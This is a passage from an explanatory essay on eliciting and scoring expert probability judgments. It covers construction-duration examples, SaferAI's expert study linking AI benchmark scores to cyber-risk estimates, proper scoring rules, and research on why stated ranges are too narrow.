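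The case for asking about observable outcomes rests more on opinion than on tests. *Indirect prior elicitation for generalised linear models with R package indirect*, a software guide, reports that indirect questions are "generally" thought to be easier. But in some of the experiments that Werner and colleagues review, more direct questions worked better. In one, business students judged how strongly pairs of quantities were related, such as height and weight. Estimating the correlation directly was more accurate and produced fewer contradictions than answering questions about probabilities. The worst results came from asking for the probability that both quantities would be low (or high) together. Other researchers consider direct estimates of correlation unreliable even when trained statisticians make them. In a separate comparison of five techniques, the most accurate was to ask how the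 expectation for one quantity would change if the other turned out higher, which is close to Hosack's question.

This evidence applies only partly to the engineer. Height and weight vary together across a population that anyone can observe, whereas she has to judge how the errors in her own estimates for two crew sizes are related.

The answer also has to be precise when the correlation is high. Suppose the analyst asks the expert how probable it is that the average for six workers will exceed her median for six, given that the average for four exceeds her median for four. With normal distributions, an answer of 80% implies a correlation of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 3.7 weeks for the saving, while 90% implies 0.95 and 1.9 weeks. Few people can reliably tell 80% from 90%, but the difference roughly halves the standard deviation. Asking directly for a range for the saving is much less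 sensitive to small errors in the answer, so it is better whenever the expert can understand the question.

In *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), Mikkola, Martin and colleagues say that analysts still seldom use any of these methods. The paper attributes this to methods that work for only one type of model, tools that don't connect to the software analysts already use, and a lack of convincing success stories.

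### Curves that bend

A straight line through the engineer's estimates for four and six workers gives 10 weeks for eight workers and 5 weeks for ten. She believes neither figure, because a site gets crowded as workers are added. Her medians for crews of two, four, six, eight and ten might be 34, 20, 15, 12 and 12 weeks, so each extra worker saves an average of 7 weeks when the crew grows from two to four, but no time when it grows from eight to ten.

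*Prior distribution elicitation for generalized linear and piecewise-linear models* (Garthwaite, Al-Awadhi and colleagues, 2013) describes a method in which an expert uses a computer to draw how one quantity depends on another as a chain of straight segments. This lets her show a bend in the relationship without giving a formula for it. She marks her medians on a graph, then draws other quantiles to show her uncertainty. The program converts the drawing into a joint normal distribution for the coefficients, including one for each segment.

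Hosack points out that when there are several inputs, the method assumes they don't interact, meaning that the effect of one can't depend on the value of another. If the model predicts weeks directly, extra workers must save as many weeks on soft ground as on rock, even if the engineer thinks otherwise.

### Worst, likely and best curves

Experts may not be able to give worst, likely and best curves the way they give three points, because no single curve may be the worst everywhere. Suppose the engineer has two theories about a large job. The first is that there is a lot of work but it is easy to divide, so the job takes 32 weeks with four workers and 10 with eight. The second is that one machine limits the pace, so the job takes 22 weeks with four workers and 20 with eight. If both curves are straight, they cross at six workers and 21 weeks, so the first theory is worse for smaller crews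 and the second for larger ones. The same happens with doses if one theory predicts a little harm at every dose and another predicts none below a threshold but a steep rise above it.

One workaround is to draw one curve through the worst value at each crew size and another through the best. The worst curve then runs from 32 weeks down to 20, and the best curve from 22 down to 10. Both show four extra workers saving 12 weeks, although the engineer thinks the saving is either 22 weeks or 2. Curves built this way can be accurate at every crew size and still hide all of her uncertainty about the slope.

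Adding probabilities does not solve the problem. If the worst curve joins the expert's 95% quantiles at five crew sizes, the true value has a 5% chance of being above the curve at any given size. The chance that it is above the curve at one or more of the five sizes is also 5% if the expert's errors are perfectly correlated, but 23% if they are independent.

The client can instead ask for each curve to be a scenario with a cause and a probability, such as "the work divides easily, 50%" and "one machine sets the pace, 50%". Because each scenario is a relationship that could hold, he can then work out the range of savings at any crew size and the range of crew sizes for any saving. Two scenarios are probably too few for a real decision, and the engineer may struggle to give probabilities to more than a handful. But three curves with no stated meaning are worse, because the client can't tell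 whether the worst-case curve is a single scenario or joins worst cases estimated separately for each crew size.

### From AI test results to estimates of risk

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has used experts to estimate how the risk of cyberattacks depends on what an AI model can do, a relationship for which there are almost no data. The input is the AI model's performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The outputs are the factors in a risk model, such as the probability that an attacker completes a certain step.

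SaferAI ran a pilot first, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) report in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and 330 minutes for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed at one step of an attack if it used a model that could solve that task but none harder. They knew the baseline estimate, a 25% probability of success without AI. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task to read, answer, discuss and revise.

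Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded the responses of two who had misread it. These are the final estimates of the other five for the easiest task and the second hardest:

| Expert | Group | Easiest task | Second-hardest task | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 28% | 60% | 32 |
| 3 | A | 28% | 55% | 27 |
| 4 | A | 28% | 60% | 32 |
| 5 | B | 25.5% | 33% | 7.5 |
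| 7 | B | 25.5% | 33% | 7.5 |

The experts nearly agreed about the easiest task, perhaps because they all started from the same baseline, but they disagreed about the slope. Group A thought that a model able to solve such hard tasks would greatly help groups with limited skills, while group B thought that tidy test problems show little about messy real work. Members of each group heard one another's reasons, so the five opinions are closer to two independent ones.

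Each expert gave single probabilities with no ranges, so the pilot measured how much the experts disagreed but not how unsure each one was. The order of the tasks may also have made the slope too steep, since some participants said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time as the tasks got harder. The time a task takes people is also an uncertain measure of its difficulty, because a task can take a long time when it is tedious but not difficult. Expert 1 gave 45% for the second task and only 40% for the third, which had taken the human team three times as long.

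For the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each made about 50 estimates, covering the factors of one risk model at five levels of AI capability, then made them again after a discussion. This time they answered the four-step question, so each estimate came with a range and a confidence. The organisers also defined "can solve" a task, which had confused people in the pilot, as succeeding more than nine times in ten (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

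The analysts fitted a curve to each estimate and combined the factors by simulation. In each run, the computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculated the total risk. Drawing all the factors from the same expert preserves one kind of dependence, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage.

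The simulation leaves out other kinds of dependence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but the model doesn't link the two. Such a link can greatly change the probability of extreme results. Suppose two factors could each turn out to be double or half the best guess, with equal probability. Their product is four times the best guess with a probability of 25% if they are independent and 50% if they move together. The experts also answered separately at each capability level. As with the engineer's ranges for two crews, their ranges show how unsure an expert is about the risk at each level, but not how unsure she is about the increase from one level to the next.

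The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. A probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two estimates can be, whereas the number of attackers has no such upper limit. The smaller spread for probabilities therefore does not necessarily mean that the experts understood them better.

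Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they perhaps should if they know that their colleagues disagree. The rank correlation between distance from the average and the width of the range averaged 0.38 across experts, and ran from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation may be a sign of overprecision, but it is weak evidence because the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave the same estimate at every capability level. This expert may have believed that the estimate shouldn't depend on capability, or may have been tired after dozens of similar questions.

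SaferAI put the same questions to five simulated experts, which were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a different professional background. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Their estimates also differed less from one another than the human experts' did, as one would expect from copies of a single model. They expressed less uncertainty too, especially at high capability levels. It isn't yet known whether their narrower ranges are justified, because there are no outcomes to compare them with (a later section covers how well calibrated language models are in general).

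The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, even though their instructions said the imagined AI could solve all the easier tasks too. The total risk based on human experts' estimates rose steadily with task difficulty. But the human experts had seen all the task descriptions together, which may have prompted them to give higher estimates for harder tasks.

Both studies' estimates of the risk from "today's" AI are out of date, because newer models are more capable than the ones they treated as current. The estimated relationship stays useful for longer. If the hardest task a new model can do lies within the five levels, an analyst can use the relationship to make a new estimate without consulting the experts again. Beyond the fifth level, the analyst has to extrapolate, starting from the level where the experts' estimates of quantities differed most. Murray and colleagues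 advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

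## How stated confidence is scored against outcomes

Once the engineer's jobs have finished, the client can count how many of her 90% ranges contained the true duration. But someone who knows nothing about building work can also get exactly 90% right. He could answer "0 to 1,000 weeks" for nine jobs and "500 to 501 weeks" for the tenth. The first nine ranges would contain the true duration and the last would miss it, but the client would have learned nothing about how long any of the jobs would take.

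Width alone is also a poor test, because the narrowest range would always win. The client has to judge calibration and informativeness together, and decide how much extra width to accept to avoid a miss.

### The interval score

Robert Winkler proposed an exchange rate in 1972. His interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the truth falls outside it. For a range from $l$ to $u$ with a stated probability of $1-\alpha$,

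$$\text{interval score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance by which the truth falls outside the range})$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each week by which the range misses the outcome adds as much to the score as 20 weeks of width. Suppose a job takes 30 weeks. A 90% range of 8 to 28 weeks is 20 weeks wide and misses by 2, so it scores 20 + 20 × 2 = 60. A range of 6 to 34 weeks scores only its width, 28. If the job had taken 20 weeks, the narrower range would have had the better score, 20 against 28.

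The factor of $2/\alpha$ gives the engineer a reason to report her range honestly. If she moves its upper end one week later, she adds 1 to her score for certain, but avoids adding 20 if the job runs past the new end. The move improves her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of running past the new end is more than 1 in 20. She therefore does best to end her range at her 95% quantile and, by the same reasoning, to start it at her 5% quantile. A formula is called a proper scoring rule if experts expect their best score from reporting what they really believe, though a later section explains why a risk-averse expert may still report something different from what she believes.

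In the distribution that the engineer gave at the start, those quantiles are 9 and 25 weeks. If that distribution is what she believes, these are the scores she should expect for several 90% ranges she might state:

| Range stated (weeks) | Her real probability for it | Width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 25 | 90% | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 to 28 | 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
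| 10 to 22 | 80% | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 to 22 | 90% | 14 | 6 | 20 |

In the last row, 8 to 22 weeks scores worse than 9 to 25, even though she is 90% sure of it and it is shorter, because all of the remaining 10% lies on the late side. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that, for broad classes of distributions, no scoring formula can reward honest reports of the shortest 90% range, or of just any 90% range. If the client plans to keep score, he should ask for a range that leaves a 1-in-20 chance at each end.

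He should also set the probability himself. *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) shows that experts who choose their own can score better by answering dishonestly. When Cooke's example is scaled to a job that is equally likely to end at any moment in a 20-week span, an honest 90% range averages a score of 19 (lower is better). An expert who names only the midpoint, a "range" of zero width, and claims to be 40% sure of it averages 16.7. The four-step question allows this because it lets experts choose their own confidence. Rescaling every range to 90% before scoring prevents it, since a range of zero width stays at zero width and then averages 100, but the score then depends partly on the rescaling rule.

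A forecaster whose ranges contain the outcome more often can still have a worse score. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked AI models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions taken from the news. In one comparison, GPT-5.1's ranges contained the outcome 76.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5's 72.6%, but Opus 4.5 had the better average score (6.74 against 7.42, where lower is better). Qin and Andriushchenko took logarithms of the ranges and outcomes before scoring them, because otherwise questions with answers in the millions would outweigh those with answers below ten. A client can do the same to average scores for estimates in weeks and in pounds, provided that every value is positive.

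The penalty for missing the true value rises with the stated confidence. At 99% confidence, each unit of miss adds as much to the interval score as 200 units of width. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Overconfident* that AI models' 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Widening the ranges cut the average interval score by more than half, even though the extra width adds to the score.

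### Scores for quantiles and whole distributions

An expert may give only one quantile, such as a duration that the job has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding. The client might think of paying her a bonus whenever a job finishes within that time, but then she should say "1,000 weeks". Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, shows that any scheme of this kind pushes the answer to one end of the possible values. The quantile score, also called the pinball score, avoids this by counting the distance as well. For a stated quantile $q$ at probability $\tau$ and an outcome $y$,

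$$\text{quantile score} = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

If the engineer's 95% quantile is 28 weeks and the job takes 30, she scores 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If the job takes 20, she scores 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. Each week of underestimation adds 19 times as much to her score as a week of overestimation, so she gets the lowest expected score by stating her actual 95% quantile. The interval score for a 90% interval is 20 times the sum of the scores for its two ends. If her 5% quantile is 8 weeks and the job takes 30, the lower end scores 1.1 and the upper end 1.9, so the interval score is 60.

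For a fixed-value question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer gave a 17.5% chance that the job would take more than 20 weeks, so she scores 0.68 if it does and 0.03 if it doesn't.

The continuous ranked probability score does the same for every possible deadline at once. At each deadline $x$, it takes the expert's probability $F(x)$ that the job will be done by then, subtracts 1 if the job was done and 0 if it wasn't, squares the result, and adds up over all deadlines:

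$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

The score is in weeks, and for a single duration stated with certainty it equals the size of the error. If the job takes 14 weeks, the engineer's table scores 1.2 and a bare estimate of "12 weeks" scores 2. If it takes 30 weeks, the table scores 12.2 and the bare estimate 18. If the job takes exactly 12 weeks, the bare estimate has the better score, 0 against 1.6, but on the engineer's own probabilities the expected score is 2.6 for the table and 4.2 for the bare estimate.

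The logarithmic score, the main alternative, is the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. It penalizes surprises far more heavily. The engineer's table gives no probability to anything beyond 28 weeks, so a job of 30 weeks would give her a score of minus infinity. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) mentions a US flu forecasting contest that cut this score off at −10, which made it no longer proper.

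Different scores can rank the same forecasts in a different order. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as hospital beds needed. The first has a mean of 60, and the second is narrower, with a mean of 80. The count turns out to be 190. The first forecast does better on the logarithmic score, because its wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the median with the interval scores of several ranges, because its quantiles lie closer to 190. A hospital that planned for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first.

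With its usual weights, the weighted interval score approximates the continuous ranked probability score. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) points out that forecasters adopted those weights for this resemblance, not because they suited any public health decision. If the client cares only about a penalty clause at 20 weeks, he would do better to score the engineer's probability of meeting that deadline than her whole distribution.

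| What the expert gives | Score that can grade it |
|---|---|
| A probability for a named value | Brier score |
| One quantile | Quantile score |
| A range with a fixed probability and equal tails | Interval score |
| A median and several such ranges | Weighted interval score |
| A full distribution | Continuous ranked probability score, logarithmic score |
| Worst, likely and best cases without probabilities | None |

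A good score doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) imagine two weather forecasters who each spread 1,000 forecasts evenly from a 5% to a 95% chance of rain. The first is perfectly calibrated. With the second, it rains on 1% of the days he gives a chance below 50% and on 99% of the other days. His Brier score, where lower is better, is little more than half the first forecaster's, even though it rains on only 1% of the days he says "45%". Nane and Cooke conclude that equal scores do not imply equal quality. I think the second forecaster does know more about the weather, as his score suggests, but a client who took his "45%" literally would be badly misled. The client should look at the hit rate as well as the score.

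### How little a short record proves

If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten 90% ranges, there is about a 1.3% chance that six or fewer will contain the true value, so a result that poor is good evidence of overprecision. Eight out of ten neither shows overprecision nor rules it out. A perfectly calibrated expert would get eight or fewer 26% of the time, and an expert whose "90%" ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time would get eight or more 38% of the time.

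With 100 ranges the client could do much better. If he doubted anyone with 84 hits or fewer, he would wrongly doubt 4% of perfectly calibrated experts and correctly doubt 87% of those whose true hit rate is 80%. Few experts answer that many questions. In the 49 studies that Nane and Cooke analysed, experts usually answered ten calibration questions (questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know), and the number ranged from 7 to 21.

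Average scores are no more reliable on a short record, because one bad miss can dominate them. If the engineer says 8 to 28 weeks for each of ten jobs and one takes 60 weeks, that job scores 660, while the other nine score 180 in total if they all fall within the range. Another engineer might look better only because she never had to estimate the 60-week job.

The client should compare experts on the same questions. In one study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered the same 16 questions, and Nane and Cooke looked at where the truth fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in that position, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, also compares models question by question, because their accuracy rises and falls together from one question to the next.

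### Outcomes that move together or never arrive

All these chances assume that hits and misses are independent from one job to the next. Ten jobs on neighbouring sites in one wet winter are closer to a single test. If all ten 90% ranges hit or miss together, a perfectly calibrated engineer has a 10% chance of no hits. Even with a correlation of just 0.2 between hits, ten jobs provide only about as much evidence as four independent ones.

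Scoring can also reward gambling when outcomes are related. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a set of questions that all depend on who wins an election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible results, but one who answers every question as if the winner were certain has a good chance of ranking first. The paper suggests testing forecasters over several separate periods, because the gamble rarely succeeds in all of them. For the client, that means collecting jobs from different seasons and sites before he judges anyone.

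The answers to some questions are never known, such as how long a job would have taken with a different crew. Other answers come too late to be useful, such as the year in which machines can do every human task. The client can instead ask about nearer events that draw on the same knowledge, such as when the foundations will be finished, but skill at judging foundations may not extend to permits. The client can also check the expert's answers for contradictions without waiting for outcomes, but consistent answers can still all be far too optimistic.

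A client who scores only the jobs finished by December leaves out many that overran, which makes the hit rate look better than it is. If the estimate for a job was 8 to 28 weeks and the job is still running in week 29, he can already count it as a miss, but he can't calculate its interval score until it ends.

### Three points without probabilities

The engineer's original estimates of 8, 12 and 28 weeks came with no probability, so the client has no $\alpha$ or $\tau$ to put into the formulas. If he supplies one himself, his choice decides the result. With an outcome of 30 weeks, her range scores 28 as a 50% range, 60 as a 90% range and 220 as a 98% range. A rival's range of 6 to 34 weeks scores 28 at all three levels, so she ties at 50% and loses badly at 90% and 98%.

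Treating "worst" as an absolute limit doesn't help with scoring. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no ordinary scoring formula rewards honest reports of such a limit. Suppose a job can't take more than 28 weeks, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance that it takes 100. That chance moves the limit from 28 weeks to 100 but hardly changes the outcomes the client will see, so it hardly changes any average score. An infinite penalty for every miss would solve the problem in theory, but no client can impose one. A job that took 29 weeks would disprove a limit of 28, but no outcome could show that a limit of 1,000 weeks was too high.

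The middle number has a similar problem. The engineer does best to give her median, 14 weeks, if the client grades it by the size of the error, and her mean, 15.2 weeks, if he squares the error. No score rewards her for giving the mode of a continuous quantity. The client could instead ask which four-week span is most likely to contain the finish, and count hits. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this rewards an honest answer, which for her is 10 to 14 weeks. But it tests where she expects the job to end, not how sure she is.

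Plain answers allow some weaker tests. If 8 of 40 jobs run past her worst case, as in the earlier example, the client learns roughly what she means by "worst", though with so few jobs the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%. This helps him read her next estimate but can't show that she was overprecise. The same caution applies to an experiment in which Qin and Andriushchenko stopped telling two AI models to give 90% ranges. GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75% to 68%, and its average interval score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. The models gave less useful ranges without a stated level, but the 68% hit rate can't be counted as a failure to reach 90%, because the ranges no longer promised that level.

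The client can also check, without using probabilities, whether the engineer gives wider ranges for the jobs where her estimates turn out to be further off. If she doesn't, he can't use her ranges to judge which jobs are risky. All 11 models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested gave wider ranges, to some degree, where their estimates were further off. But passing this test doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough, since an expert who halved every range would pass just as easily.

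## Why stated ranges are usually too narrow

Analysts who check people's ranges against the outcomes usually find too many misses. The best-known early evidence is in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969. Their participants were students on courses at Harvard Business School who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, every student gave a median, two quartiles and two outer values, but Alpert and Raiffa described the outer values differently to different groups. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, list how often the truth fell outside them:

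| Outer values requested | Misses if well calibrated | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | No stated figure | 38% |

The wording made little difference. Nearly half of the true values lay beyond what the students had called the minimum or maximum possible.

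Later experiments gave similar results. In Moore and Healy's summary of them, 90% ranges contain the true value less than half the time. In Soll and Klayman's 2004 experiments, 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time, or 57% when people gave the two ends separately.

### Specialists in their own fields

Many of those experiments used general-knowledge questions, but professionals also give ranges that are too narrow. In 1992 Russo and Schoemaker reported that when people working in advertising, oil and money management answered questions about their own fields, their 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time. According to *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, the effort ranges that software developers call "90%" or "almost sure" typically include the actual effort only 60% to 70% of the time.

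The largest set of professional forecasts comes from chief financial officers. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 of their probability distributions for stock market returns for *Managerial Miscalibration*. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time. When markets were uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their calibration was at its worst. Executives who were miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms.

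The 13,300 ranges amount to far fewer separate tests, because everyone surveyed at the same time was forecasting the same return. One crash could make nearly all of their ranges miss together. The hit rate in another decade might be quite different from 36%, but it would have to more than double to reach 80%.

Expertise seems to improve the ranges without improving the hit rate. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one subject. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which produced more hits, but they were also narrower, which produced more misses, and the two effects cancelled out. A client would still do better with the experts' ranges, because a narrower range with the same hit rate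 is more informative. But he can't assume that the engineer's "90%" is more trustworthy than his own just because she knows more about building.

### Where ranges are wide enough

Weather forecasters are the main exception among professionals. In two studies by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's highest temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. But in a study by Staël von Holstein, 28 participants forecast temperature and rain up to five days ahead and did about as badly as Alpert and Raiffa's students. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether the good results came from training, experience, special instructions or the particular quantity being forecast.

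Familiarity with the subject can also affect whether ranges are too narrow. In an experiment by Pitz, people split the possible values of a quantity into three parts they considered equally likely, so the truth should have fallen in the middle part 33% of the time. It did so 23% of the time for the populations of countries and 27% for the heights of well-known buildings, but 47% for the ages of famous people, where the middle parts were too wide.

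Budescu and Du found that 50% ranges were too wide and 70% ranges about right, but their participants forecast quantities such as share prices from a series of past values. Alpert and Raiffa's students answered without such data, and their 50% ranges contained the truth only about a third of the time. An analyst therefore can't assume that every expert's 50% ranges are too wide, or that 70% is a safe level to ask for.

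Stated ranges can be too narrow even when people have relevant data. In 1973 Brown gave 31 people long historical records for 14 quantities, such as quarterly figures for the consumer price index, and asked for their 1% and 99% quantiles. The true value fell outside those quantiles 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, a range from the lowest to the highest figure in the record would have contained the true value.

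Experiments that drew questions at random from a defined set, such as household incomes in large US cities, still found overprecision, but it was milder than in the trivia studies. These experiments, described below, address the objection that researchers throughout this literature pick surprising questions. For example, many sensible people will be confidently wrong if a quiz asks whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

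### Rival explanations

The oldest explanation is anchoring. The engineer thinks of 12 weeks first, moves outwards from it to find her limits, and stops too soon. Pitz found some support for this when he offered six people bets on ranges they had stated a few days earlier. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle part, which held a third of the probability, although the outer parts should be better bets when ranges are too narrow. Pitz suggested that their best guess had too much influence on their choices.

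If anchoring were the main cause, people who state a best guess first should give narrower ranges. The studies of question order described earlier gave little support for this. Soll and Klayman also found the same hit rates whether people gave their median before, between or after the two ends of the range. In Selvidge's study, the truth fell outside the range from the 1% to the 99% quantile 8% of the time when people gave their quartiles first and 16% of the time when they gave the extremes first. Anchoring could still explain the narrow ranges, because people may think of a best guess even when nobody asks for one.

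A second explanation is that people look for reasons their first idea is right. The engineer remembers jobs that took about 12 weeks and doesn't try to think of any that took 30. If so, asking her for reasons she might be wrong should help, and Hu and Simmons (2023) cite several experiments in which instructions of this kind reduced overconfidence. This explanation would also explain why people give wider ranges when they consider each end separately, since they have to search their memory twice. But the ranges Soll and Klayman's participants gave that way still contained the true value only 57% of the time, when they should have contained it 80% of the time.

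Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed in 2007 that the search may be fair but too small. People recall a handful of cases and treat their spread as the spread of all cases. A small sample usually leaves out the extremes, and its average is also slightly wrong. Suppose the engineer recalls four past jobs at random and uses their average and standard deviation as if they were exact. If durations follow a normal curve, this is how often her ranges would contain the truth, compared with Alpert and Raiffa's students before training:

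| Range | Hit rate from four recalled cases | Students' hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 33% to 36% |
| 98% | 83% | 54% to 79% |

Small samples could therefore explain the students' quartiles, but not all of their misses at the extremes. The calculation also can't explain Budescu and Du's 50% ranges, which were too wide.

*Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found that people are better at judging how likely a given range is to contain the true value than at producing a range themselves. The small-sample theory does explain this. If the client asks how likely the job is to take between 8 and 28 weeks, the engineer can answer with the share of the jobs she recalls that fall in that range. The share in a small random sample is often wrong, but it is right on average.

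A fourth explanation is that people would rather give an informative range than a safe one. Yaniv and Foster (1995) argued that people avoid very wide ranges because they are of little use to the listener. An engineer who answered "between 2 and 90 weeks" would almost certainly be right, but the client might hire someone else. On this view, a narrow range may not reflect what the engineer believes. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people who had given "90%" ranges could be only about 50% confident in them. Software developers asked for 75%, 80%, 90% or 98% ranges have also given ranges of similar width, as if they had ignored the percentage and given whatever range seemed sensible.

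Rewarding people for honest answers should distinguish this explanation from the others. Someone who gives narrow ranges only to be helpful should widen them if they lose her money, while someone with a poor sample in mind would not know that she needed to. According to a comment on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a LessWrong post, most studies of ranges did not use payments that reward honesty. Where researchers did offer rewards, ranges were still too narrow. Pickhardt and Wallace gave some students course credit for good answers and others feedback from a scoring rule, and neither changed the number of misses. These rewards were small, though, and an engineer bidding for a contract has a much stronger reason to sound precise.

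These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If the engineer recalls too few jobs, the client should give her the firm's records. If she recalls only the jobs that suit her first idea, he should ask what could make her wrong. If she narrows her range to be helpful, he should tell her he wants an honest range even if it looks useless.

### Ignorance that people do not add in

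Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, tested another possible explanation. The engineer is uncertain about the next job both because jobs vary and because she doesn't know exactly how much they vary or what their average is. Her distribution for that job should therefore be wider than her best guess at how jobs vary.

Suppose she thinks that jobs scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 4 weeks, and she is unsure of the average itself by 3 weeks. If the two errors are independent, the right standard deviation for the next job is

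$$\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5 \text{ weeks.}$$

If an expert leaves out her uncertainty about the average, her 90% ranges will contain the truth only 81% of the time, assuming normal distributions. If she takes a simple average of 4 and 3, her ranges will be narrower still and will contain the truth 75% of the time.

To test whether people make this kind of mistake, the researchers needed to compare a stated distribution with two others, the real spread of cases and the spread that the person's knowledge justifies. They illustrate their method with an imaginary judge who estimates the finishing time of a random runner in the 2016 Boston Marathon. Her probabilities and the real shares were:

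| Finishing time | Judge's probability | Real share of runners |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | 5% | 5.5% |
| 3:00 to 3:59 | 12% | 57.6% |
| 4:00 to 4:59 | 25% | 28.7% |
| 5:00 to 5:59 | 38% | 7.8% |
| 6 hours or more | 20% | 0.4% |

The judge thinks runners are much slower than they are. To measure how concentrated her distribution is, the analyst sorts the bins from the most to the least probable and adds up the probabilities as he goes. This gives the chance that the runner is in her top bin, her top two bins, and so on. The analyst then does the same with the real shares, once in their own order and once in the judge's order:

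| | Top bin | Top two | Top three | Top four | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's probabilities | 38% | 63% | 83% | 95% | 0.395 |
| Real shares, largest first | 57.6% | 86.3% | 94.1% | 99.6% | 0.689 |
| Real shares, in the judge's order | 7.8% | 36.5% | 36.9% | 94.5% | −0.121 |

The last column is an adjusted Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for the concentration of wealth. If $A$ is the area under the curve of running totals, drawn on axes from 0 to 1, and $N$ is the number of bins, then

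$$\text{concentration} = \frac{N}{N-1}\,(2A - 1)$$

It is 0 when all bins have the same probability and 1 when one bin has all the probability. It can be negative only in the last row, where the bins the judge rated most likely may turn out to contain the fewest outcomes.

The judge's distribution is far more concentrated than her knowledge justifies, although it is less concentrated than the real one (0.395 against 0.689), so she hasn't underestimated how much runners differ. She gives her top two bins a 63% chance, but they contain only 36.5% of runners. Across her top one, two, three and four bins, she overstates the chance of a runner falling in them by an average of 25.8 percentage points, which is half the difference between 0.395 and −0.121.

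Soll and colleagues asked 594 people online questions like this about commuting times, education, home prices, incomes and temperatures in randomly chosen US cities, and paid them bonuses under a proper scoring rule. The average concentration of their distributions was 0.435, close to the real 0.404. Their knowledge justified a concentration of only 0.238, so they overstated their chances of being right by about 10 percentage points.

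The researchers told some participants the median for each city. Knowing it made them more accurate, so they had good reason to give narrower distributions than the others, but the two groups' distributions were almost equally concentrated (0.433 and 0.437). In a second experiment, with 672 people, the researchers told some of them the most common bin for three questions but not for the next three. These people didn't spread out their probabilities more when they no longer had that information.

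A third experiment, with 960 people, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. One group estimated, for example, what percentage of a city's workers were in the most common category of commuting times, whichever category that was. The other group chose the category they thought was most common and gave the chance that a random worker was in it. Anyone who might have chosen the wrong category should give a lower answer to the second question. Across all topics, the first group's answers averaged 42.4%, when the true figure was 41.0%. The second group's averaged 41.0%, when the true figure was 28.0%. People were nearly right about how cases vary but 13 points too sure of their own choice.

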